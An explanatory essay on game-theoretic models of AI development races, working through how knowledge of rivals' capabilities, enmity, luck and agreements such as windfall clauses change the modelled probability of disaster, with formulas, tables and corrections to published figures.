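# Does knowing a rival's AI capabilities make an AI race safer? What the game-theoretic models show

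## What the race models contain and what counts as stability

In an AI race, companies or states compete to be the first to develop very capable artificial intelligence. Each competitor can go faster by spending less time and money on precautions, but a serious accident could harm everyone, including those who lost the race. Researchers study these races with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. They have not agreed on whether knowing a rival's AI capabilities makes a race safer or more dangerous. A competitor that has been cutting corners out of fear might become more careful if it learns that its rival is far behind. But a competitor that learns its rival is only just ahead might take slightly fewer precautions, because that would be enough to win.

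The wartime race for the atomic bomb had both elements. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) recall in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that the physicist Edward Teller privately urged the US government to delay so that his colleagues could check whether a fusion reaction might ignite the atmosphere. Uncertainty about Germany's progress was a reason to hurry. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

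### The parts the models share

Most later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams compete. Each team has a capability, x, which is how good it is at building the technology before accounting for precautions. Each then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team's score is x − s, and the highest score wins.

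A team's score is its capability x minus its safety level s, so choosing more safety means giving up speed. Suppose the front-runner, the team with the higher capability, has x = 0.7 and chooses s = 0.5, for a score of 0.2. The laggard has x = 0.6 and chooses s = 0.3, so it scores 0.3 and wins. The winner's technology works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so the chance of disaster in this example is 70 percent. The loser's precautions make no difference in the basic model, though Emery-Xu and colleagues later relax this assumption.

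Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and an upper limit μ, the capability spread. A team that drops every precaution adds one point to its score. If μ is 10, two teams' capabilities differ by more than 3 points on average, so the extra point seldom changes their order, but if μ is 0.5, it can overturn any lead.

Emery-Xu and colleagues model states rather than teams and add a parameter for decisiveness, m, which is how surely a small lead in score wins the race. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows the state with the higher score becomes nearly certain to win. Low decisiveness differs from ignorance, because a state may know its own capability and its rival's exactly and still lose to luck.

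The prize for winning without a disaster is 1, and a disaster gives everybody 0. A competitor whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a competitor does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. For competitor 1 against competitor 2 the expected payoff is therefore

s₁ × P(1 wins) + (1 − e) × s₂ × P(2 wins).

With equal chances of winning, s₁ = 0.8, s₂ = 0.6 and e = 0.5, competitor 1's expected payoff is 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55. When both sides choose the same s, winning is worth e × s more than losing. So a competitor without enmity (e = 0) has no reason to overtake its rival, and the incentive to reduce safety grows with e.

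Other models have the same parts in different forms. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that each choose a speed between zero and a maximum at every moment. Capability is the sum of past speeds, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the whole class of models as races with a shared risk of catastrophe and a large prize that only the winner gets.

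*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows only two safety levels, a pause (s = 1) and a race (s = 0.85, a 15 percent risk of catastrophe). It values a safe win at 1, a safe loss at 1 − W and a catastrophe at −C. Adding C to every payoff and dividing by 1 + C changes no choices and gives the 2013 model's scale, with enmity e = W/(1 + C). For instance, W = 1 and C = 1 is the same as e = 0.5. A competitor that fears catastrophe far more than losing therefore has low enmity. The freedom to set C above 1, which the paper presents as a departure from the 2013 model, is a smaller change than it looks.

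The hazard factor, h, is the probability of disaster if the winner took no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues in effect set it at 1, since s = 0 makes disaster certain. Better methods of controlling AI would lower h, and the relevant goal is intent-aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably tries to do what its developer or operator wants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use a similar rough definition of alignment and list the misuse of aligned AI as a separate catastrophic risk. In the race models, an AI that escapes its makers' control falls under disaster, while an AI that obediently helps a rival dominate others falls under enmity, so intent alignment by itself reduces only the risk of disaster.

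### Equilibrium, and two kinds of dilemma

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only its own. One can picture the players in a race reaching it step by step, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the others until no player gains from cutting further. An equilibrium can be a bad outcome, such as a reckless race.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report by the American research organisation RAND, contains a game that shows how much the outcome depends on the payoffs. Two countries each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to develop AI at a baseline pace or to accelerate at the expense of precautions. The first to finish receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk of catastrophe.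 Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances of finishing first, and a country that keeps the baseline pace while the other accelerates has a smaller chance. As an illustration, suppose that smaller chance is 20 percent, A = 10 and B = 2.

| What the countries do | Payoffs if c = 1 | Payoffs if c = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 |
| One accelerates (its payoff first) | 7.4 and 2.6 | 4.4 and −0.4 |
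| Both accelerate | 5 and 5 | 2 and 2 |

With c = 1 this is a prisoner's dilemma. Accelerating gives a country a higher payoff whether its rival holds back (7.4 versus 6) or accelerates (5 versus 2.6). In the only equilibrium, both countries accelerate and get 5 each, although they would both be better off if both held back and got 6 each.

With c = 4 the same game is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt or a coordination game. Each country now does best by matching the other, holding back if the other holds back (6 against 4.4) and accelerating if the other accelerates (2 against −0.4). Mutual restraint and a mutual race are therefore both equilibria. Both countries prefer restraint, but each fears being the only one to hold back. The game becomes a trust dilemma when c exceeds (0.5 − 0.2) × (A − B), here 2.4, because the added risk then outweighs the gain in first-mover advantage.

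In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, knowing what the rival will do doesn't change a country's best choice, because accelerating is better either way. In the trust dilemma, the best choice depends on what the rival is likely to do, and with the figures above, a country should hold back as long as it puts the chance of the rival accelerating below 40 percent.

The models also use Bayesian Nash equilibrium, which applies when players do not know everything about each other. Each player follows a rule that sets its action for each thing it might privately know, and no player can do better by changing only its own rule, given the odds it assigns to the others' private facts. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the risk alike. Suppose instead that each country privately puts c at either 1 or 4, and knows about the other only that a quarter of countries have c = 1. A country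 with c = 1 accelerates whatever the other does. A country with c = 4 expects 4.4 from holding back and 3.8 from accelerating, so it holds back. These choices form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. If half of countries have c = 1, they no longer do, because a country with c = 4 then expects 2.8 from holding back and 3.2 from accelerating. In most of the race models the private fact is capability, and the rule assigns a safety level to each possible capability.

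Researchers disagree about which dilemma describes the actual competition over AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma and reject it. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the risks of war, losing control of the AI and domestic tyranny are so great that no state would want to race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) alone. In their illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and lone restraint 0. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11 percent likely to hold back, compared with 60 percent in the RAND-style example above.

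A lot therefore depends on the 10. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (Papenhausen, 2026), a post on a discussion site, states the key assumption more openly. If pausing is worth 0, winning W and catastrophe −D, building alone beats pausing only when the probability of catastrophe is below W/(W + D). Someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good should want a mutual pause once that probability passes 10 percent. A reader objected that winning might be at least as good as catastrophe is bad, which would raise the threshold to one half or higher. That disagreement is about what the people in charge want, so the algebra cannot settle it.

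Fear of a rival can also lead a state to build despite disliking the risk. Katzke and Futerman imagine a United States that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It judges the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds. It would decide not to build if something credibly lowered the 20 percent chance to below 10 percent.

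### Four things a competitor may learn

"Knowing a rival's capabilities" runs together several kinds of knowledge which the models treat differently.

A competitor may learn its own capability, which it does not necessarily know already. Armstrong and colleagues point out that an organisation can know its staff and resources well and still have little idea how hard AI is to build or which approach will work. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat complete ignorance of this sort as a lower bound on what a competitor knows, since real states usually have some idea of how to build the technology they are pursuing.

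A competitor may also learn its rival's capability. The literature compares three cases: no information, where nobody knows any capability; private information, where each competitor knows only its own; and public information, where everybody knows everyone's.

Competitors cannot see the rival's safety level in any of those three cases, so they have to infer it from the rival's incentives. In practice, outsiders mostly see how well a rival's systems perform, which is closer to the score x − s than to x or s alone. A score of 0.3 could come from a weak developer taking few precautions (0.6 − 0.3) or from a strong one taking every precaution (1.3 − 1), and the two call for different responses.

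Finally, a competitor may learn whether the rival is keeping an agreement, such as a joint pause in development. Verification means checking this, or any other claim, using evidence that does not depend on the rival's word. Katzke and Futerman distinguish verification, which changes only what each side believes, from a commitment device, which changes the payoffs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) puts the first cheater's chance of winning the resulting race near one half if the cheating is detected quickly, and much higher if the cheater can build a lead before being detected.

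These kinds of knowledge are hard to separate in practice. Inspectors checking that an army does not use a forbidden weapon may learn which weapons it does use, and political scientists have blamed this problem for the rarity of arms control treaties. An AI inspection meant to confirm compliance could likewise reveal capabilities.

An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. Armstrong and colleagues used the term for their finding that more knowledge of capabilities raises the danger. The encyclopedia entry *AI race* on the EA Forum, an effective altruism site, mentions that the model itself could also be a hazard, because teams that hear secrecy is safer may become secretive and so make trust between rivals harder to build.

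### Three meanings of "stable"

Writers on AI races call a situation stable in at least three senses besides the bare technical one of an equilibrium.

Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al. measure safety by the probability of disaster, averaged over the capabilities that competitors might have. By this measure, a race can become safer without ending and without any competitor making a promise.

Other authors use "stability" to mean an agreement that holds. This requires mutual restraint to be an equilibrium and each side to be confident enough that the other will keep to it. Even a prisoner's dilemma can support restraint if it is repeated and the players care enough about the future, because each can respond to cheating by racing in later rounds. Abraham and colleagues note that this threat works only if countries can detect the cheating.

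In nuclear strategy, stability instead means that no side has a reason to strike first. In a 1990 joint statement, the United States and the Soviet Union sought this through weapons that could survive an attack. Katzke and Futerman fear that superintelligence would undo this stability, because a nuclear-armed state that expected to lose the race might attack the winner's data centres and chip factories while it still could. They cite a war game in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that rivals may attack to prevent a shift in power, but they leave this out of their model and study the risks of the technology itself.

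A result about one kind of stability need not carry over to another. A laggard that learns it is hopelessly behind may give up the prize and stop cutting corners on safety, which makes an accident less likely. The same news may convince it that its only remaining chance is to attack. It also gives the laggard a strong reason to want an agreement, and the front-runner perhaps less reason. Secrecy has mixed effects too. Katzke and Futerman argue that rivals will keep pace if spies can steal the leader's research, and may turn to force if spies cannot.

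## When the front-runner always wins: three levels of knowledge about capability

Armstrong and colleagues' model, first published in 2013 and again as a journal article in 2016, shows the effect of knowledge in its simplest form because it leaves out luck, so the team with the highest score always wins. Each of n teams chooses its safety level s once, and every team knows n, the capability spread μ and the enmity e. A team's capability x is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ. The three cases differ only in what the teams know about capabilities when they choose s.

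A team that cuts its safety level by a small amount ε becomes slightly more likely to win, and winning is worth es more than losing to an equally careful rival. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in every race the team would have won anyway, though a lower hazard factor would make this increase smaller. In equilibrium, the expected gain from the first effect equals the expected loss from the second.

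### Nobody knows any capability

If no team knows even its own capability, all teams are in the same position. In a symmetric equilibrium they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A cut of ε changes the result only when the team would otherwise have lost by less than ε, and the chance of that is ε/μ for any number of teams. The gain is therefore es × ε/μ and the cost is ε/n. Setting them equal gives

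s = μ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller.

The probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), and it is zero once μ reaches en. If two teams race with e = 1 and μ = 1, both choose s = 0.5 and half of races end in disaster.

### Each team knows only its own capability

A team that knows its own x can match its safety level to it. Armstrong and colleagues assume that more capable teams end up with higher scores, since a team for which extra capability was a handicap would throw some of it away. The most capable team then always wins, and a team with capability x wins with probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. The equilibrium safety level is

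s = x/(en − e + 1), or 1 if that is smaller.

With two teams this is s = x/(1 + e), and one can check it directly. A rival whose capability is higher by d scores only d × e/(1 + e) higher, because it uses the rest of its advantage for safety. By cutting its safety by ε, a team overtakes all rivals that are up to ε(1 + e)/e more capable than itself, which raises its chance of winning by ε(1 + e)/(eμ). Multiplying this by es gives a gain of εx/μ. The loss is ε times the team's chance of winning anyway, which is also εx/μ.

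When e = 1 and there are two teams, each sets its safety level at half its capability, so a team with x = 0.2 chooses s = 0.1 and a team with x = 2 takes every precaution. Weak teams take few precautions because those precautions matter only if they win, which they rarely do. A team with almost no capability therefore loses almost nothing by dropping its precautions. A slightly more capable team then has to cut its own to stay ahead, and the same pressure applies at each higher level of capability.

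The probability of disaster is 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] as long as μ is below en − e + 1. Above that it is

[(en − e + 1)/μ]ⁿ × 1/(n + 1).

### Everybody knows every capability

When capabilities are public, only the gap between the two most capable teams matters. Suppose the front-runner chooses s. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to go below s − gap, and winning would then be worth just under s − gap. Letting the front-runner win is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking does not pay as long as es is no larger than the gap, so the front-runner can raise its safety level to

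s = gap/e, or 1 if that is smaller.

With capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5 and e = 0.5, the front-runner chooses s = 0.4. The runner-up could catch up with the front-runner by choosing s = 0.2. But it would then get 0.2 from winning, the same as the 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 it gets from losing, so it has no reason to lower s further.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also derive the runner-up's safety level in this case, (1 − e) × gap/e, which is 0.2 here. Both teams then have a score of 0.3, although one is 0.2 more capable. The runner-up never wins, but the front-runner can't be more careful without being overtaken.

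The gap between the top two teams averages μ/(n + 1), so for μ up to e the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)]. When μ is larger than e, the front-runner takes full precautions in races where the gap exceeds e, which adds the term (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ] to the expression. For two teams, the probability is then e/μ − e²/(3μ²).

### Which case is safest

The formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

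| Enmity e | Capability spread μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.19 |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know nothing about capability, and the formulas imply the same for any number of teams and any positive enmity up to 1. A team that knows nothing cannot react to being weak or to having a rival close behind. It chooses a safety level for an average race, where a small cut in safety rarely changes the winner but always adds risk if the team wins.

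More knowledge generally raises the danger, but there are exceptions when private information is compared with public information. Armstrong and colleagues write that public information can be safer when μ and enmity (e) are both low. Their formulas imply more broadly that, for any number of teams, public information is safer whenever μ is below e and e is below 1. At e = 1, the two are equally dangerous up to μ = 1, and public information is more dangerous beyond that.

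At high μ, races are riskier with public information than with private information. With private information only a weak team takes risks, and since the most capable team wins, the winner takes risks only if every team is weak. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 10, a team takes full precautions once its capability reaches 2, and both fall below 2 in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of races. The average risk in those races is one third, so the total risk is 1.3 percent. With public information the winner takes risks whenever the runner-up is close, however strong both are. The gap is below 1 in 19 percent of races, and the average risk in those races is about half, so the total risk is 9.7 percent. Doubling μ to 20 cuts the total risk to about a quarter of its previous level with private information, but only to about half with public information. With n teams, the total risk falls in proportion to 1/μⁿ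 with private information and 1/μ with public information.

At low μ all the teams are weak by this standard, so private information loses its advantage, and the comparison depends on how strongly safety responds to enmity in each case. With public information, a runner-up that doesn't much mind losing gives up even when the gap is small. The front-runner's safety level is gap/e, so halving e doubles it. With private information the divisor is 1 + e, so halving e from 1 to 0.5 only reduces it from 2 to 1.5. The weakest teams still have almost nothing to lose, and they still lead the others to take less care.

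The last row of the table is the most extreme example. At e = 0.1 the teams barely care who wins, yet with private information they run a 70 percent risk of disaster. That figure deserves some suspicion. If both teams started from full precautions, a team with no capability could add at most 0.005 to an expected payoff of 0.9 by cutting its safety. The 70 percent depends on teams pursuing such small gains and on all the others anticipating it, step after step up the range of capability. At e = 0 exactly, it is an equilibrium for every team to take full precautions.

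For two teams with e up to about 0.6, public information becomes riskier than private information when μ exceeds [(1 + e)² + e²]/(3e). The switch comes at μ = 1.67 when e = 0.5 and at about 4.1 when e = 0.1. Emery-Xu and colleagues print this condition with (1 + e)³, which would put the switch at 2.4 for e = 0.5. The 2013 formulas give (1 + e)². At e = 0.5 and μ = 2, they put the risk at 23 percent with public information and 19 percent with private information.

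From this comparison, Armstrong and colleagues tentatively suggest encouraging teams to share what they know when μ and enmity (e) are low, and to keep it secret when either is higher, though they doubt that anyone could influence this much. They see more promise in steering research towards approaches where skimping on precautions brings little advantage, which amounts to raising μ. A higher μ and a lower e reduce the risk at all three levels of knowledge.

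### More teams

Additional competitors make the race more dangerous with no information and with public information. Without information each team wins less often, so it bears the cost of its own cuts less often. With public information, the gap between the best two of five teams is usually smaller than the gap between two teams. Private information is the exception, as these figures for e = 0.5 show:

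| Capability spread μ | Teams | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.021 | 0.08 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.19 |

At μ = 6, going from two teams to five reduces the risk with private information from 2.1 to 0.5 percent, because it is less likely that all five are weak. But each team also cuts safety more when it has more rivals, and the risk rises to 3.8 percent with ten teams and 46 percent with twenty. At low μ, Armstrong and colleagues write, more teams will certainly make matters worse, though in their formula a third team slightly lowers the risk when e is below one seventh.

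They suggest encouraging teams to merge. Splitting a team would help only in rare situations, and the new teams would have to forget what they knew about each other's capabilities.

### Can a team stay ignorant?

The no-information case gives the lowest risks in the model, so it matters whether real competitors could be in it. Armstrong and colleagues defend it on the grounds that developers may not know how hard AI is or which approach will work. Only the second kind of ignorance supports the no-information case, because the approach that works could favour either developer. Uncertainty about how hard AI is affects all teams alike. If two developers know that one is 0.2 ahead, but not how far they both still have to go, the public-information formula applies unchanged because it depends only on the gap.

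Teams also have a reason to end their ignorance. Take two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1, which both choose s = 0.5 and each expect a payoff of 0.25. Suppose one of them secretly learns its own capability. If it is the strongest possible (x = 1), it does best to raise its safety to 0.75, and if it has no capability at all, it does best to lower its safety to 0.25. Its expected payoff rises to 0.27, and the risk of disaster falls slightly, from 50 to 48 percent. But the other team has the same reason to find out. Once both know their own capabilities, and each allows for what the other will do, the risk is 67 percent and each expects only 0.17. Each team therefore has a reason to learn its capability even though both end up worse off, and their ignorance would not last unless something kept them from testing their own systems.

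Today's developers seem to be somewhere between private and public information. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* distinguishes firms' deployed capabilities, which are public, from their internal ones, which are often private. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that information could be uncertain and fuzzy, but leave this out to keep the model simple.

### Certain victory, fixed capabilities and the price of safety

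Emery-Xu and colleagues call it a strong assumption that the highest score always wins, since it requires competitors to understand the research process perfectly. The assumption matters most with public information, where the two best teams have equal scores whenever the capability gap between them is smaller than e, and the model has the more capable one win. Even a little luck would give the runner-up a real chance of winning, which would change both teams' choices.

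In the Armstrong model, a team with a large known lead uses it to take full precautions, but Roussel and colleagues write that certainty about the capability superintelligence requires might instead encourage a confident front-runner to race. In their model, countries can only pause or race, so a front-runner cannot spend part of its lead on safety. Which model is the better description depends on whether precautions can be taken in small steps, such as testing a system for another month, or only by stopping development altogether.

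The model also fixes who takes part and how capable they are. A team that learns its rival's capability can change its precautions, but it can't raise its budget, hire people or leave the race. The payoffs suggest that these limits matter a good deal. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that when luck plays no part, the front-runner's payoff is gap/e and the runner-up's is (1 − e) × gap/e, as long as the gap is below e. In the example with capabilities 0.7 and 0.5 and e = 0.5, these payoffs are 0.4 and 0.2. If the runner-up invests enough to halve the gap, the front-runner cuts its safety to 0.2 and the runner-up's payoff falls to 0.1. To do better than before, the runner-up would have to raise its capability from 0.5 to above 0.8, more than 0.1 ahead of the front-runner.

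If teams could adjust their budgets in response to public information, some laggards would probably give up and others would try to leap ahead, while few would choose to close the gap gradually. Races would then be close less often than the model assumes, or at least for less time. Because the danger of public information at high μ comes entirely from close races, the model may overstate it. Teams may not behave this way, though, and a laggard may want to catch up for reasons that the payoffs leave out.

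The model also assumes that each unit of safety reduces speed by a full unit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar assumption central to their case against racing, and they cite Armstrong and colleagues among its defenders. In *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader objects that AI developers may need to be safe in some respects for their systems to be effective in the real world. If each unit of safety reduces speed by only half a unit, the results are the same as if μ were twice as large. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1, the risk falls from 50 to 0 percent with no information, from 67 to 33 percent with private information, and from 67 to 42 percent with public information. Every case becomes safer, but public information is now riskier than private information, whereas before the two were equally risky. The same reader proposed adding a government regulator,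 which the model lacks.

### Secrecy and agreements

The teams in the model cannot make agreements. They decide once, without talking, so *Cooperating against Catastrophe* classes the model as a static game. The lack of agreements is a serious limitation for any advice to keep capabilities secret, because Armstrong and colleagues admit in a footnote that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement would need. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing is likely to promote secrecy and hinder public debate about the risks, and would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

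*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a windfall clause to the model and calculates which firms would sign it. A windfall clause is a promise by AI firms to donate a large share of any enormous future profits to good causes. If the winner gives much of the prize away, losing is less bad, so the clause lowers the effective enmity. How much a firm dislikes the clause depends on its donation enmity, which measures how bad it is for the firm when money goes to good causes. A donation enmity of 0 means this is as good as winning the money itself, and 1 means it is as bad as a disaster.

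In the example with a gap of 0.2 and e = 0.5, suppose donation enmity is 0.4. If both firms pledge 71 percent of the prize, the effective enmity falls to 0.2, which equals the gap, so the front-runner takes full precautions. Both firms would sign, because the front-runner's payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.71 and the runner-up's from 0.20 to 0.57. The front-runner gives up part of the prize but no longer faces a 60 percent chance of disaster.

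Bova and colleagues compare firms that sign before anybody knows who is ahead with firms that sign when all capabilities are public. Once capabilities are public, if the winner would otherwise take less than full precautions and donation enmity is at most 0.5, there is a clause that guarantees full safety and benefits every firm. The closer the race, the more the front-runner can dislike the clause and still sign it. So the close races that make public information dangerous are also the ones where firms have most to gain from an agreement, and firms can see this when capabilities are public. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, secrecy lowers the risk from 42 to 33 percent, while a clause of this kind would lower it to zero.

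This comparison may make the clause look better than it is, because it assumes that the winner keeps its promise. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with such a windfall might gain the power to disrupt legal proceedings against it. A front-runner whose lead already allows full precautions would also gain nothing by signing. When enmity is high, knowing the capabilities can make firms somewhat less willing to sign, although they were very willing beforehand.

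Bova and colleagues do not work out what happens when each firm knows only its own capability. A firm's pledge would then give its rivals a hint about how strong it is, so a firm that wanted to hide its capability might hesitate to sign.

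## When luck also decides: how disclosure can make a race safer

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, even the smallest lead guarantees a win. In practice, a weaker laboratory sometimes finds the right idea first. Emery-Xu and colleagues (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, online 2023, in print 2024) therefore let the state with the higher score win only with some probability. Their basic model is otherwise the same as the earlier one with two competitors.

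They conclude that luck changes the effect of disclosure. When luck matters, they find, a race is safer if all states know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own, except in very decisive races, where the reverse holds. However, one step in their treatment of private information is inconsistent with the rest of the model, and correcting it changes this comparison.

### How a lead becomes a chance of winning

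Each state's score is k = x − s, as before. The probability that state 1 wins is

P = exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)],

where exp is the exponential function and m is decisiveness. Economists call this a logistic contest function. It is the same as 1/[1 + exp(−m × lead)], so only the difference between the scores matters. A state with a lead has these chances of winning:

| Lead in score | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 6 | m = 10 | m = 20 |
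|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 60% | 77% | 88% | 98% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 99.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The second row helps in interpreting m. If two equally capable states race, and one takes no precautions while the other takes every precaution, their scores differ by 1. The careless state then wins 88 percent of the time at m = 2 and almost always at m = 6.

One can also think of each state as adding a random amount of luck to its score, with the higher total winning. The difference between the two states' luck then has a standard deviation of about 1.8/m, or 0.3 at m = 6 and 0.09 at m = 20.

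An earlier draft of the article, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), explains the choice of this function. The main alternative, which uses the ratio of the scores instead of the difference, suits conflicts only under ideal conditions and makes some of the averages the model needs infinite.

Decisiveness, m, differs from the capability spread, μ. A large μ means that states are likely to be far apart in capability, while a large m means that even a small gap in score settles the race.

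### Equilibrium with luck

A state that cuts its safety level by a small amount ε now raises its chance of winning by ε × m × P(1 − P). The gain is largest in an even race, where it equals εm/4, and shrinks as either state becomes the clear favourite. In equilibrium, this gain again balances the added risk of disaster.

If states do not know even their own capabilities, both choose

s = μ / (2e[F(μ) − F(0)]), or 1 if that is smaller.

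Here F(c) is the probability that the rival's capability, plus the difference in luck, is below c, so the part in square brackets is the chance that this sum lies between 0 and μ. Without luck it always does, so the bracket equals 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier μ/(2e). With luck, the sum sometimes falls outside this range, which makes the bracket smaller and safety higher. If capabilities are evenly spread, the bracket equals (2/(mμ)) × ln cosh(mμ/2), where ln is the natural logarithm and cosh the hyperbolic cosine. For μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, safety is 0.80 without luck and 0.89 at m = 10, and it reaches 1 once m falls to about 4.8.

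For private information, Emery-Xu and colleagues give a state of capability x the safety level

s(x) = ∫F(c)ᵉ dc / F(x)ᵉ, or 1 if that is smaller,

where the integral runs over all values of c up to x. Without luck, F(c) is c/μ and the formula reduces to x/(1 + e). A more capable state takes more precautions, as in the earlier model.

If capabilities are public, each state's choice depends on the gap between them. Let P be the front-runner's chance of winning. The conditions for the front-runner's safety level s₁ and the laggard's s₂ are

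s₁ − (1 − e)s₂ = 1/[m(1 − P)] and s₂ − (1 − e)s₁ = 1/(mP),

unless one of them is already at 1. The left side of each is how much more the state gets from winning than from losing. P itself depends on s₁ and s₂, so there is generally no simple formula for the solution, but Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that exactly one equilibrium exists for any m above 0.

Two cases are easy to solve. If the states are equally capable, P is one half and both choose s = 2/(em), capped at 1. As m grows without limit, the front-runner needs only a tiny lead in score to be almost certain of winning. Its extra safety then offsets the whole gap in capability, so s₁ − s₂ equals the gap, and the second condition becomes s₂ = (1 − e)s₁. Together these give the earlier result, s₁ = gap/e.

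The pair from the earlier example, with capabilities 0.7 and 0.5 and e = 0.5, shows how much luck matters:

| m | Front-runner's safety | Laggard's safety | Front-runner wins | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 61% | 3% |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 60% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 69% | 51% |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 80% | 64% |
| 50 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 92% | 67% |
| No luck | 0.40 | 0.20 | 100% | 60% |

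### More decisive races are usually riskier

The table also shows that when m is low, neither state gives up much safety, because doing so adds little to its chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that under no information and private information, risk rises with m whenever it is above zero. For public information, they prove only that risk is higher when m is very large than when m is close to 0. In their simulations, risk under public information rises steeply until m is about 20, then falls slightly.

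The last two rows of the table show why it eases. Without luck, the front-runner can use its whole advantage for safety and still win every time. At m = 50, it needs a substantial lead in score to be safe from bad luck, so it takes fewer precautions. The laggard, which is even less careful, wins 8 percent of the time.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that no information is always at least as safe as private information. As in the race without luck, this is because a state that knows nothing about its own capability cannot react to being weak. The 2022 draft claims that no information is also at least as safe as public information, but supports this only with plots for a few values of e and μ.

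### Wide gaps calm a race and narrow gaps provoke it

Disclosure has two opposing effects compared with private information. States may learn that they are far apart in capability, which gives them little reason to compete hard, or that they are nearly equal, which means a small cut in safety could decide the race.

Suppose m = 4, e = 0.9 and both capabilities are public. If the states are equally capable, both choose s = 0.56 and the risk of disaster is 44 percent. With a capability gap of 0.6, the front-runner raises its safety to 0.85 and the risk falls to 28 percent. With a gap of 1, the front-runner takes every precaution and wins 83 percent of the time, and the risk falls to 10 percent.

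In this example, the laggard becomes less careful as the gap widens from 0 to 1, and its safety level falls from 0.56 to 0.40. At such high enmity, it gains very little from a rival's victory. Its main hope is an unlikely win, so it has little reason to protect the technology it probably won't build. Wide gaps are still safer here because the front-runner has room to take precautions and usually wins. At low enmity, the laggard also becomes more careful as the gap widens, because it gets a large share of the benefit when its rival succeeds.

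Whether disclosure lowers the average risk depends on how often the gap is wide and on how states behave when they don't know the gap. If two states' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1.44, the gap is less than 0.29 in 36 percent of races, so disclosure quite often reveals a gap that is too narrow to be good for safety.

### The crossing near m = 6

In their main example, with μ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the riskiest condition switches from private to public information at about m = 6. They print figures for either side of this point and label them e = 0.2, but the figures fit e = 0.9. With e = 0.2, the public risk at m = 4 would be zero. The last column of this table gives the private risk after the correction explained below.

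| m | Private, as published | Public, as published | Private, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36% | 31% | about 24% |
| 7 | 45% | 47% | about 38% |

Their explanation is that public risk falls faster as m falls. With public information and no luck, close rivals have equal scores, and that is where extra score raises the chance of winning most, by m/4 per unit. Halving m halves that gain, so both states soon become more careful. With private information, the winner and the loser usually have quite different scores. Extra score then has little effect on the chance of winning, so a somewhat lower m hardly affects what a state gains by cutting corners. The relevant expression is the effect of a state's own score on the chance of winning, although the article presents it as the effect of m.

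This argument is weaker than it looks. When capabilities are private, a state does not know whether its rival is, for example, nearly equal or far ahead, so it has to choose one safety level for all the possibilities.

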